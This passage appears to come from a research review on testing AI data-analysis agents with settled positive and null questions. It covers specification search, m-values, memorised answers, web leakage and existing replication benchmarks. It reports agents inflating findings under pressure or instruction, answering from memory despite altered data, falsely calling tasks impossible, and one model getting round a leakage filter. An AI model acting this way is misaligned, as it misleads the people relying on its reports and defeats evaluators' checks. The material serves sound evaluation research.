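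The logs also include the agents' reasoning. Two agents ran nearly identical simple regressions and found that support for welfare was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. The agent with the anti-immigration opinion treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with the pro-immigration opinion suspected that other differences between countries were responsible, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. Looking for confounders only when the result is unwelcome creates bias, but a reader of the final report would have no reason to object, because many economists would make the same comparison.

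The choice between measuring immigration as a stock or a flow mattered most. The odds of a positive estimate were about nine times lower in specifications that used the stock and about five times higher in those that used the flow. Agents with the pro-immigration opinion had about twice the odds of using the flow.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and covers other data that chance might have produced. An m-value keeps the data fixed and covers other analyses. For a reported result *t*,

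m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

Agents given a pro-immigration opinion, an anti-immigration opinion or none generated about 6,000 specifications for the immigration question. Of these, 4,392 passed an AI review, and the total cost was about $100. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have defended either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard. About 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result at least that negative, so the human analysis had an m-value of 0.03.

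The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the analyses that human teams reported. The share would have been about 5% if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues see the excess as a sign of selective reporting. Some of it may instead reflect different methods, since about a fifth of the human specifications used model types that the agents never produced.

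A small m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. If most analysts forget to adjust for age and one remembers, the correct result will have a small m-value. On a settled question, the evaluator can count errors directly, so the m-value is mainly useful for explaining why an agent made one. A false positive with an m-value of 0.01 suggests that the agent picked an outlier. If the m-value is 0.6, many other reasonable analyses give similar results, and the evaluator should check whether the dataset is a fair negative control.

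### A belief and an order

Alizadeh and colleagues also assigned the agents a belief, which made much less difference. They told each agent that it was a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and favors tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from what that belief predicts. In a third condition, they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

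| Instruction | Claude Code: runs that found support | Codex: runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Order to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The order changed Claude Code's conclusions far more than its estimates. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex barely changed on either measure.

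Claude Code was following instructions, so its 18 verdicts were not analytical errors. But someone who read only the conclusions, without the prompt, would have been badly misled.

Claude Code's plans contained a rule for reaching the verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, in 11 runs under the neutral prompt and eight under the order to select. Alizadeh and colleagues think this drop is the main reason the verdicts changed, but their counts suggest it explains only a small part of the change. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Under the order to select, ten of the 12 runs without a rule found support, so nearly all of the eight with a rule must have done so too. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell more sharply, from ten to two. A rule in the plan is therefore little protection unless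 the evaluator applies it to the agent's estimates.

### Why the belief studies disagree

The small effect of the stated belief is not strong evidence that beliefs don't matter. Claude Code's increase from two to five runs out of 20 is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 points lower to 38 points higher. The two studies also differed in several ways that could explain their results:

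| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A paragraph, plus a reminder in every round | A short statement at the start |
| Comparison | Two opposite opinions | One opinion against none |
| Specifications | 100, compulsory | As many as the agent chose |
| Result | The one specification the agent picked | The average of all specifications, and the written verdict |
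| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

The reminder to "Recall your perspective on this research question" probably kept the opinion influencing what agents tried next. Requiring a single main finding let them select which result to report, and averaging every specification hides that selection. Comparing opposite opinions also produces a larger gap than comparing one opinion with none. The choice of model seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4.

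No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that fit the weaker result, one by Asher and colleagues and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). In both, wording that merely favored one direction shifted estimates modestly, while explicit prompting could inflate them. All of these studies used models that have since been replaced, but Liu's results with Opus 5.5 suggest that the problem remains.

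### Search presented as good practice

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, tested whether pressure can make agents search for a significant result. They had Claude Code and Codex analyze four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure. They ran 640 sessions, which works out at ten for each combination of prompt, study and agent.

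According to Balani and Panda (2026) in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. When a prompt presented searching through specifications as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and inflated their estimates. The inflation was larger when the study's design left more choices open.

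An agent that refuses an openly improper request may still carry out much the same request when it is worded respectably. Running many specifications is good practice if the analyst reports the whole range, but misleading if the analyst presents the largest estimate as the answer. An evaluator can test for this by asking the agent to fix its main specification before exploring others, and to report both the main estimate and the range.

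Before using the four studies as negative controls, an evaluator would need to check that their null results are settled. One of the published estimates is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.48, which gives a 90% interval from about −0.64 to 0.94. That interval may rule out an effect that matters if the units are percentage points, but it rules out very little if they are standard deviations. The comparison between prompts is valid either way, because every prompt used the same data, but an agent that reported an effect in that study would not necessarily be wrong.

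### Pressure on the written report

The wording of the instructions can also change the verdict after the analysis is finished. Balani and Panda gave a language model a summary of results and asked what the results showed. The four summaries described a real effect, a difference that a confounder explained, a precise null and an imprecise null. They combined each summary with four instructions and ran each combination 30 times, for 480 reports. A second language model compared the reports with the correct interpretation, and the table shows how often it judged the conclusion wrong.

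| Instruction | Real effect | Confounded difference | Precise null | Imprecise null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Be completely honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Look only for weaknesses | 97% | 0% | 7% | 70% |
| Look for any sign of an effect | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Harsh criticism led the model to treat a real effect as doubtful, for reasons such as the sample size or the effect's suspicious similarity across tasks. The 100% in the last row is more surprising, because most of those reports called the imprecise result a clean null rather than claiming an effect. The right answer was "cannot tell". Counting only false positives would have missed both problems.

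Asking for honesty didn't help with the imprecise null. When told to state plainly if the results were weak or insignificant, the model got four of 30 reports wrong, compared with one under the neutral instruction, though this difference could easily be chance. Its reports also averaged 1.6 hedging words, compared with 6.8, and plainer wording may not suit data that are too weak to support a clear answer.

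These percentages probably don't apply to other data. There was only one summary of each kind, so the 30 runs on the imprecise null show how consistently the model handled that summary, but not how it would handle others. The confounded result was flagged as failing a robustness check, which may be why no instruction changed the model's conclusion about it.

The grading was also inconsistent. The second model could label a report "tone only", meaning that the conclusion was right but the tone was not neutral. When the instruction was to look only for weaknesses in the real effect, the second model gave every report this label but also judged 97% of them to have the wrong conclusion, which contradicts the label. Making the model choose from a fixed list of verdicts would avoid the problem.

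### Choosing the wordings

Even a question that seems neutral can suggest an answer. Miao and colleagues asked "How does immigration affect public support for social welfare programs?", which assumes that it does. A better version would offer the agent three answers: the data show an effect larger than the stated margin, they show that any effect is smaller than that, or they leave the question open. Positive and negative controls must both offer these options, because an agent that saw them only on negative controls could infer the answer.

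The evaluator can then add one sentence at a time. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a similar design to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They wrote prompts with matching content that differed in whether the user asked a question, made a statement or expressed a belief or conviction, in whose view it was, and in whether it affirmed or denied the claim. This let them measure the influence of each feature separately. For a test on settled questions, four versions would cover most of what the studies above found:

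| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Hopeful | "Earlier studies suggest that the treatment changes the outcome." |
| Sceptical | "Earlier studies suggest that the treatment does not change the outcome." |
| Open search | "Explore other reasonable analyses and report how much the estimate varies." |

Every version of the instructions should be tested on both positive and negative controls. An agent that just agrees with the added sentence will have a false positive rate of 100% under the hopeful version and a detection rate of zero under the sceptical version. Testing only negative controls with hopeful wording would reveal the false positives but not the missed effects.

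An agent can reasonably take earlier research into account, so a change in its verdict is not always an error. The instructions should therefore tell the agent to base its verdict on these data alone. The evaluator should separately test an order to pick supporting results, and score whether the agent discloses that it selected them.

All versions should state the same evidence threshold. One possible rule is to report an effect only if it is significant at the 5% level after allowing for every specification tried, and to report "no effect" only if the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Because a similar rule made two of Liu's agents far too cautious, the evaluator should also run some questions without it.

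### Comparing the results

The agent should answer each question under every version, in a fresh session each time, so that the evaluator can compare its verdicts on the same data. If, on 60 negative controls, the hopeful sentence changes 12 verdicts to "effect" and two from "effect" to something else, the false positive rate rises by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 28. Running the neutral version twice shows how many verdicts change when the wording stays the same. With 60 controls of each kind, four versions and one repeat, the test needs 600 runs, which costs $1,200 to $6,000 at $2 to $10 per run.

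The report should give the false positive and detection rates for each version. An average would hide the differences between versions. For example, false positive rates of 2%, 3%, 5% and 50% average 15%, which is not close to any of them. If the test needs a single pass mark, the evaluator should decide in advance which version it applies to. The neutral version is the obvious choice unless the agent's users are likely to write hopeful prompts, in which case the hopeful version is closer to actual use.

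An evaluator can use a log of every specification to find out how a wrong verdict came about. For each negative control, the evaluator compares three verdicts: the one implied by the agent's first specification, the one implied by its final specification under the stated rule, and the one in its report. If the first specification produces too many false positives, either the agent's basic method or the control is flawed. If the false-positive rate rises between the first specification and the last, the search over specifications caused the increase. If the final estimate does not meet the rule but the report still claims an effect, the agent has misinterpreted its result, as Claude Code often seems to have done when told to select supporting results.

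The evaluator's software should keep this log, because an agent's own list may leave out the specifications it abandoned. The log should contain every command and its output, not just the fitted models, because an agent can also find out which analysis will look best by plotting the data or comparing a few averages.

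## Keeping remembered answers out of the test

A log shows every analysis an agent ran, but not whether the agent already knew the answer. A question becomes settled when several teams study it and publish their findings, and language models learn from those publications. The better settled a question is, the more likely its answer was in the agent's training data. Ding and colleagues think benchmarks that take their answers from published papers are the most exposed to this problem.

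### Two kinds of memory about nulls

On a positive control, memory usually helps, because the agent recalls that the effect exists. On a negative control, it can help or hurt. For example, when testing the claim that seeing the US flag makes Americans more conservative, an agent that remembers the failed replication can answer "no effect" without opening the file. An agent that remembers only the original paper may expect an effect and keep trying specifications until it finds one. For less famous claims, an agent is probably more likely to remember only positive papers, given the publication bias that Chauhan describes.

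Studies that use language models in place of human participants have had mixed results on null findings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites evidence that models often produce significant effects where studies of people found none. But in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), simulated participants seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate. Neither result comes from an agent with data to analyze.

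The two kinds of memory can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent's analyses give false positives 20% of the time. Out of 100 negative controls, it remembers 50 as failed replications, remembers 10 as real effects, and analyzes the other 40. It will report about 18 effects, 10 from memory and 8 from analysis. The measured rate of 18% is close to the true 20%, although only 40 of the verdicts came from analysis. If the agent instead remembered 50 as failed replications and analyzed the other 50, the measured rate would be about 10%, half the true rate.

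### An experiment that changed the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' correct answers came from the data. Most of their questions came from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in many individual cells. They found that 22 of 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic calculated from the files. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, leaving 18.

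They made three new versions of the data for each question:

- In the first, they kept the evidence, but reordered the cells and genes and renamed the labels.
- In the second, they withdrew the evidence, for example by deleting the gene that was the correct answer.
- In the third, they reversed the evidence, for example by swapping the values of two genes, so that the data supported a different option.

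They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also passed all the files, including the originals, through the same program, because an agent in an early trial had detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

One question is which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark's scoring gave this answer full marks.

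The three Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly on average with the original data, and 83% with only the question and some background. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents kept 77% of the available credit. They said in only 35% of those runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of the runs where they said so, they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed to support a different option, the agents switched to that option in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%.

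Zhang and Li combine these results into a measure they call evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts only if it meets all three conditions:

1. With the original data, the agent gives the correct answer.
2. With the evidence withdrawn, it changes its answer or says that the data cannot decide.
3. With the evidence reversed, it gives the answer that the edited data support.

An agent that always answers from memory scores zero. One that picks at random from four options scores about 5% (¼ × ¾ × ¼). The Claude agents averaged 41%.

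| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The least accurate agent, Haiku, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from changing its answer when evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter measure that requires the agent to report the missing evidence, all the agents score between 17% and 28%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

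To test whether memory was responsible, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, their accuracy barely changed (94% before, 91% after), so the agents could do the analysis. With coded names, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The remaining failures came largely from runs with withdrawn evidence, because an agent could still choose the fourth option by ruling out the three it could measure.

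Adding the answer option "The provided data are insufficient" helped keep remembered answers out of the test. The Claude agents never chose it when the data were intact. They chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence, and the credit they got for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, because reversed data do support an answer. In those runs, credit for the original answer fell from 30% to 21%.

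### Why the scores rewarded ignoring the data

The benchmark scores an agent's answer against a fixed key. After a reversal, an agent that follows the data loses the mark because its answer doesn't match the key, while an agent that ignores the data keeps it. A run that followed the reversal had only a 0.11 chance of outscoring one that did not, where 0.5 would mean that neither was more likely to score higher.

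This is partly built into the experiment, since the scoring program did not account for the edits. In normal use, the data match the answer key. The credit given after evidence was withdrawn is more worrying, because it shows that an agent can earn most of the marks without the decisive data.

Zhang and Li also gave the original key to an AI judge, which relied on it even though it could read the agent's log, including any statement that a gene was missing. With Opus 5.5 as judge, the chance that a run following the reversal scored higher was 0.12. It rose to 0.83 when they told the judge that matching the key was not enough and that answers without support from the agent's own analysis must score low. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the same change raised it from 0.10 to 0.73.

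### Asking without the data

The easiest defence is the no-data baseline recommended earlier, although it only measures the problem and doesn't prevent it. If an agent answers 83% of 18 questions correctly without data, the data could improve its score on only about three.

The evaluator should calculate separate error rates for positive and negative controls, using the answers the agent gives without data. An agent that says "effect" on 90% of positive controls and 85% of negative ones is mostly giving that answer regardless of the question. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the agent knows the answers or can guess them from plausibility.

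The baseline describes the question set as a whole, not individual verdicts. Zhang and Li's agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where the answer they gave without data had been right, and in 57% of runs where it had been wrong. Removing the questions they could answer without data would therefore still have left runs in which they ignored the data.

In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) found much less evidence of memorisation in 52 tasks taken from laboratory notebooks, papers and datasets. In these tasks, an agent designs experiments, and a simulation based on the laboratory's records returns the results. Without tools, Opus 5.5 could name the source of nine tasks but could not recall the conclusion of any. It scored 43.3 out of 100 on those nine and 43.2 on the 22 it did not recognise.

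They also ran two agents on 33 of the tasks with no budget for experiments, and neither passed any. This is only limited evidence that the agents didn't remember the answers, because the scoring also checks whether a conclusion rests on evidence obtained during the run, so an agent that remembered every answer could still have failed.

### Disguising the variables

Hiding names stops an agent from recognising a question by its wording, and rescaling the values makes the data harder to recognise. Multiplying a column by a constant leaves its correlations and z-statistics unchanged, so the verdict stays the same provided the task gives the equivalence margin in the new units. Liu hid the names of the stock-market predictors and rescaled their values.

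Other clues can remain. Models could still answer one of Zhang and Li's ten questions without data 80% of the time, because the background described a study of an eye disease that they knew. A file with exactly 6,344 people in 36 samples might also reveal that the data come from the first Many Labs project. Removing a random 5% of the rows would hide the total and reduce precision only slightly.

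The main drawback of disguising variables is that it removes information an analyst needs. An agent that sees "acid-reducing drug" and "bleeding" can suspect that early symptoms led to the prescription, but not if it sees only *x*₃ and *y*. Disguise therefore suits randomised experiments better than medical records. *LLM-ACES* (2026) replaced the names in a set of equation-finding problems with generic labels and found that the problems became much harder. The model may have been recalling equations, or the labels may have prevented it from using its knowledge of the systems. For observational data, the evaluator can instead use a cover story with different variables that have the same causal relationships.

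### New and unpublished results

If a question was settled after the model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned the final result from that data. Few questions qualify, because few large studies appear in any year and a positive control needs two independent replications. The questions also soon become unusable, because the next model may have learned the answers.

The model may also have been trained on the earlier literature. If a large new study finds no effect where older papers reported one, recalling those papers would lead the agent to the wrong verdict, so a correct "no effect" is good evidence of analysis. If the new study confirms the older papers, a correct "effect" is weak evidence because the agent could have recalled it. Testing on recent questions can therefore raise both an agent's false positive rate and its detection rate above what its analysis alone would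 produce.

Unpublished results avoid the cutoff problem, but outsiders have not checked them, and their owners may not let an evaluator send the data to a commercial model. An evaluator could instead use studies that a journal accepted before anyone knew the results. Reviewers have already approved their methods, and agents could be tested between the end of the analysis and publication. A single such study would still rarely settle a question.

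### Blocking the web

An agent with web access can look up what it does not remember. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. The agent may find links that reveal which benchmark it is taking, find the source article behind a question, or find the question with its answer.

The simplest defence is to turn off the web, as Zhang and Li did. They also checked all 16,091 tool calls in their 2,944 runs and found no outside access. But the agent then cannot read about methods or the background to a question.

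Agents need web access for some tasks. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, in which agents answer medical questions from published evidence. The questions and answers come from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, which combine the studies on a treatment. These reviews are usually available online, so an agent could simply copy the review's conclusion.

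Jung and colleagues therefore put a filter, which they call a clean room, between the agent and the web. It removes search results that come from the Cochrane database, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. When the agent opens a page, the filter removes content that contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand. The filter caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of the target reviews, and about 93% of what it removed was a leak. Most of what it missed was indirect, such as news stories about a review. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filter by remembering a review's identification number and using it to fetch the article from another database. The researchers closed that route and expect to find others.

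They tested the agents on 268 reviews that appeared after the training cutoffs of all the models in the main comparison. The table gives F₁ scores for how well the agents' claims matched those in the reviews.

| System | No web | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

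Every system scored lower in the clean room. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' performance on the open web came from finding the review itself. The filter also removed some harmless material, but probably too little to explain a fall from 0.508 to 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 in the clean room.

A model can still recall answers from its training data when web access is blocked. GPT-5.1 did slightly better with no web access than in the clean room. Choosing recent reviews helps, but some are Cochrane updates of older reviews, and updates usually keep the same conclusions. A model trained on an earlier version may therefore recall the answer to a "new" review.

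To keep its questions recent, SciConBench now adds reviews every month. It tests each new model on a fixed core set and on up to four of the latest monthly sets. Scores on the core set can be compared over time, and the monthly sets can show whether those scores are rising because newer models have learned the answers.

### Editing the evidence

Of these defences, only editing the data can show whether a particular verdict depended on the evidence. Wan and Zhu kept the wording of some tasks but changed the true cause of the laboratory's problem to another documented one. The agent's conclusion matched the new cause in eight of ten usable cases, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 97%.

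*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave models data from altered versions of known laws. It first checked which published formulas the models could write down from a description of the variables alone. On the best-known laws, models recovered the published part of the altered law 92% of the time, compared with 61% on the least known. They recovered the complete altered law only 12 to 13% of the time, however well known the original was. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models found the published part but none found the rest.

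In a test that includes both effects and nulls, the evaluator can ask each question twice in the same words, with a different dataset each time. The first dataset is the real one, and the second is a version of it with an effect planted if the real result is null, or with the data shuffled to remove the effect if there is one. An agent that answers only from memory gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once. Whatever it remembers, its detection rate equals its false positive rate and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

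A third version can have too few rows to decide, so the right verdict is "cannot tell". An agent that chose at random among the three verdicts would get all three versions right about 4% of the time. Shuffling a column calls for a different verdict from deleting rows. When Zhang and Li shuffled the genotypes in a genetics problem, no agent said that the evidence was gone, and agents reported estimates near zero. Zhang and Li counted this as a failure to notice, but in a test with a "no effect" verdict, that verdict would be correct if the estimates were precise enough.

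Editing takes more work than the other defences, because three versions require three times as many runs and somebody has to check every file. The edited data also have the same weaknesses as other constructed data, including too little confounding. The edit must look plausible, or the agent may reasonably reject it.

### Whether using prior knowledge is a fault

Rods and cones are the two kinds of light-sensing cell in the eye, and the gene RHO makes the pigment that rods use. In one of the reversed files, RHO was about 70 times as active in cones as in rods. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods", and many biologists would agree.

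Zhang and Li accept that distrusting such data can be good practice, but give three reasons why it doesn't excuse their results:

- Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology.
- Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67% of runs, compared with 61% overall).
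- Evidence-grounded accuracy, they argue, doesn't penalise prior knowledge, only answers that fail to respond to the evidence.

The first two points are persuasive. The third is only partly right, because an agent still fails the third condition if it explains why it suspects a labelling error and keeps the established answer. Some of the questions also ask about facts outside the file, which deleting a column doesn't change. For example, researchers used PECAM1 to identify endothelial cells in the tendon study.

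The evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by asking the agent both what these data show and what it believes given everything it knows. Only the first answer should count towards the error rates. An agent that reports "RHO is highest in cones in this file, but I suspect a labelling error" has then answered correctly and given a useful warning.

Agents don't always rely too heavily on what they know. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments step by step. Prior knowledge improved their results on average, but not reliably, and the models changed their beliefs more after each new result than a rational agent would. Those tasks had no famous answer to recall, which may explain the difference.

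### Screening a question set for memory

Asking a model what it remembers is not enough to rule out remembered answers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the references and main claims of 180 papers. They asked whether it knew each paper, which direction the effect took (including null) and what the test statistic was, and told it not to guess. It answered yes for 14 papers, and none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published one. But an agent can answer "effect" without remembering the effect size, and Holtdirk and colleagues note that earlier exposure to a paper could help in subtler ways.

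*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked agents to name the paper behind anonymised data and code. They rarely could, though this doesn't rule out partial exposure. Other checks compare a model's performance on the original and reworded questions. *CleanScore* (2026) warns that these detect only memory tied to the wording, so a model that passes may still remember the answers.

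A screening procedure should therefore combine several checks, and the evaluator should run it on every model before the main test:

1. Compare each sentence of the task description with the answer key, and remove anything that hints at the result. Bao and colleagues automated this with a program that looks for paraphrases, which they calibrated on 20,000 rewritten sentences.
2. Ask for a verdict without data or web access, five times in fresh sessions. Allow only "effect" and "no effect", since "cannot tell" would hide a guess.
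3. In separate sessions, give the model the claim and ask which studies tested it and what they found. Then give it the data file without the question and ask where the file came from.
4. Include some questions that the model certainly knows, such as the Stroop effect, and some about invented variables. If the checks miss the famous questions, they are too weak to trust. The invented ones show how often the model says "effect" out of habit.
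5. Sort the questions by what the model did. Some it recognises, some it answers the same way every time without naming a source, and on others its answers vary.
6. Disguise the questions it recognises or always answers the same way, and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the answers don't change, use those questions only in pairs with edited data.
7. Run the agent on both versions of about 20 questions. If its verdict often stays the same when the evidence changes, read the logs before going further.
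8. Save the results with the model's name, version and date, and keep the answer key and edited files offline.

Five identical answers in step 2 don't prove that a model remembered the answer, because it can make the same plausible guess every time. The evaluator should keep the same questions for every agent and report error rates separately for those its model answered correctly without data and those it didn't. Deleting the first group would leave mostly questions where the model's guesses are wrong, which would make the agent look worse than it is. It would also leave a different set for each model, so their scores would not be comparable.

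## Existing evaluations built on published findings

Researchers have used published findings to build several tests of agents. The tests differ mostly in how much the agent receives. In some, it gets the original data and code and only has to run the code, while in others it gets little more than a research question.

To test whether agents report effects that aren't there, an evaluation needs questions whose right answer is a null result or a failed replication. Of the eight evaluations below, only ReplicatorBench has a clear count of these, at 19 claims. P-Bench certainly includes some null results. The other six test almost entirely whether an agent can recover a published result.

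### Original data and code

SocSci-Repro-Bench tests only whether an agent can reproduce published results from a paper's own data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes its 221 tasks, which come from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The benchmark's team ran each paper's code three times and kept a result only if all three runs matched the published one. The agent gets the anonymised data and code, has no web access, and answers questions such as how large a coefficient is or which measure in a figure has the highest value.

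Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered between 92.6% and 94.5% of the tasks correctly in three runs. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered between 58.4% and 65.3%. Much of the gap came from how well each agent got old code to work. Claude Code fixed every missing package and broken file path, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

Ten tasks have "No Data" as the right answer. For example, one study of cheating in online surveys used a German and an American sample but released only the German data, so nobody can calculate the American figure from the files. These tasks test whether an agent admits that it cannot answer, and both agents got all ten right in every run. They are not null results, because missing data is no evidence about an effect.

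When the researchers also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the ten tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents copied the missing number from the text. When the researchers supplied the paper and told the agents to prefer results close to it, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. The researchers blame the instruction for both agents' declines, but it lowered only Codex's score, since Claude Code did worse with the paper alone.

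Another 29 tasks have yes-or-no answers, and some of these are about whether an effect is significant at the 5% level. A "no" on one of those is the closest this benchmark comes to a null result, and it is unclear how many of them have that answer. Because the agent runs code that somebody else wrote, a correct "no" shows that it read the output properly, but not that it would stop at a null result if it could choose the analysis.

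Memory seems to have helped the agents little. Claude Code scored 93.3% on papers published before its training cutoff and 96.2% on later ones, and Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. The researchers also ran both agents on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both scored 100% when titles and authors were visible. When these were removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the agents had been retrieving or inferring answers. Unfinished tasks could also explain most of Codex's decline, since it failed to complete 16.7% of the tasks after the removal and none before.

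### Data without the code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce published results without the original code. A language model extracts a description of each paper's methods, omits all results, and turns the tables into blank templates. The agent gets the description, the data and the templates, and has to write its own code to fill in the templates. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them. The evaluation uses 48 economics and political science papers that people had already confirmed were reproducible.

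Depending on the agent, 75 to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, and the three best agents reached about 85% or more. The best was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents. More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. Guessing "positive" every time would match 68% of the signs. The percentages leave out coefficients the agents never produced, which were between 12% and 33% of the total.

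The agents did not have to give a verdict, so no item has "no effect" as its answer. The grading would also work poorly for null results. Each number gets a letter grade based on its percentage difference from the original, and a number with the wrong sign gets an E. Suppose the published coefficient is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.05, and the agent finds −0.002. The two estimates differ by only 0.06 standard errors and both indicate no clear effect, but the agent gets an E. An evaluator who adds null results to a benchmark like this should instead grade the difference between estimates measured in standard errors, which Kohler and colleagues also report.

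Many of the errors came from the papers. One paper did not explain that 200 stood for Democrats in the data, and an agent that guessed 100 got the wrong result. Results also varied between runs. When the researchers ran two agents three times on 20 papers, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25 to 32% of the comparisons between runs.

In astrophysics, *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a paper with the key numbers masked. It has 111 tasks from 20 papers, and most of the tasks were written by one of the source paper's authors. One simple task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria (the answer is 864,268), while the hardest would take an expert weeks. Every answer is a quantity, so no task has a null result as its answer.

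The best of seven models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%. Counting only its best attempt at each paper would raise this to 39%, so it could do many tasks that it did not do reliably. Agents often stopped early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computing. When Ye and colleagues made the models guess without running code, the models got under 9% right. When the researchers left the numbers in the paper unmasked, some agents copied them and scored 15 to 20 points higher.

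### A claim and its data

Holtdirk and colleagues' assessment of 180 studies comes closer to a test on settled questions, because the agent has to reach a verdict. It gets a claim, the paper and a dataset, writes its own analysis, and decides whether the data support the claim, show the opposite or are inconclusive. The researchers ran the agent five times on each study and took the majority verdict.

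| Model | Same conclusion as the paper | Effect size within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 34% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83% | 31% | 55% |

The researchers dropped studies with no directional claim and coded every original effect as positive, so the expected answer is apparently always "support". An agent that always answered "support" without opening the data would match every paper and score higher than all three models.

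In some of the mismatches, the agent may have correctly reported a null result. Where the original data were unavailable, the researchers used data from a later replication but still compared the agent's verdict with the original paper. If the replication had failed, an agent that read its data correctly would count as disagreeing.

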